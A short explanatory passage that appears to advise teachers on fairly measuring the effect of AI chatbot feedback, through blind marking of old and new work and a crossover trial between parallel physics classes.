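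Teachers can compare current students' work with earlier students' work more fairly without a researcher. They can set the old assignment again in class, without AI, then remove names and dates, shuffle the old and new work together and have a colleague mark it. This rules out direct help from a chatbot and guards against biased marking, but the two groups of students still differ.

A department with four parallel classes can run a small trial of AI feedback. Two classes, chosen by lot, use it while studying electricity, and the other two do without. For the next unit, on forces, they swap. Everyone takes the same unassisted test after each unit, so each student is compared with themselves, and a harder unit affects both groups equally. With 120 students and a correlation of 0.7 between their scores on the two tests, the margin of error would be about 0.14 standard deviations, or somewhat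 more if whole classes respond differently. The department would have a result by half-term for its own students and the chatbot they use, though habits from the first unit may carry over into the second, and two units are too short to show the effect of a year of AI feedback.
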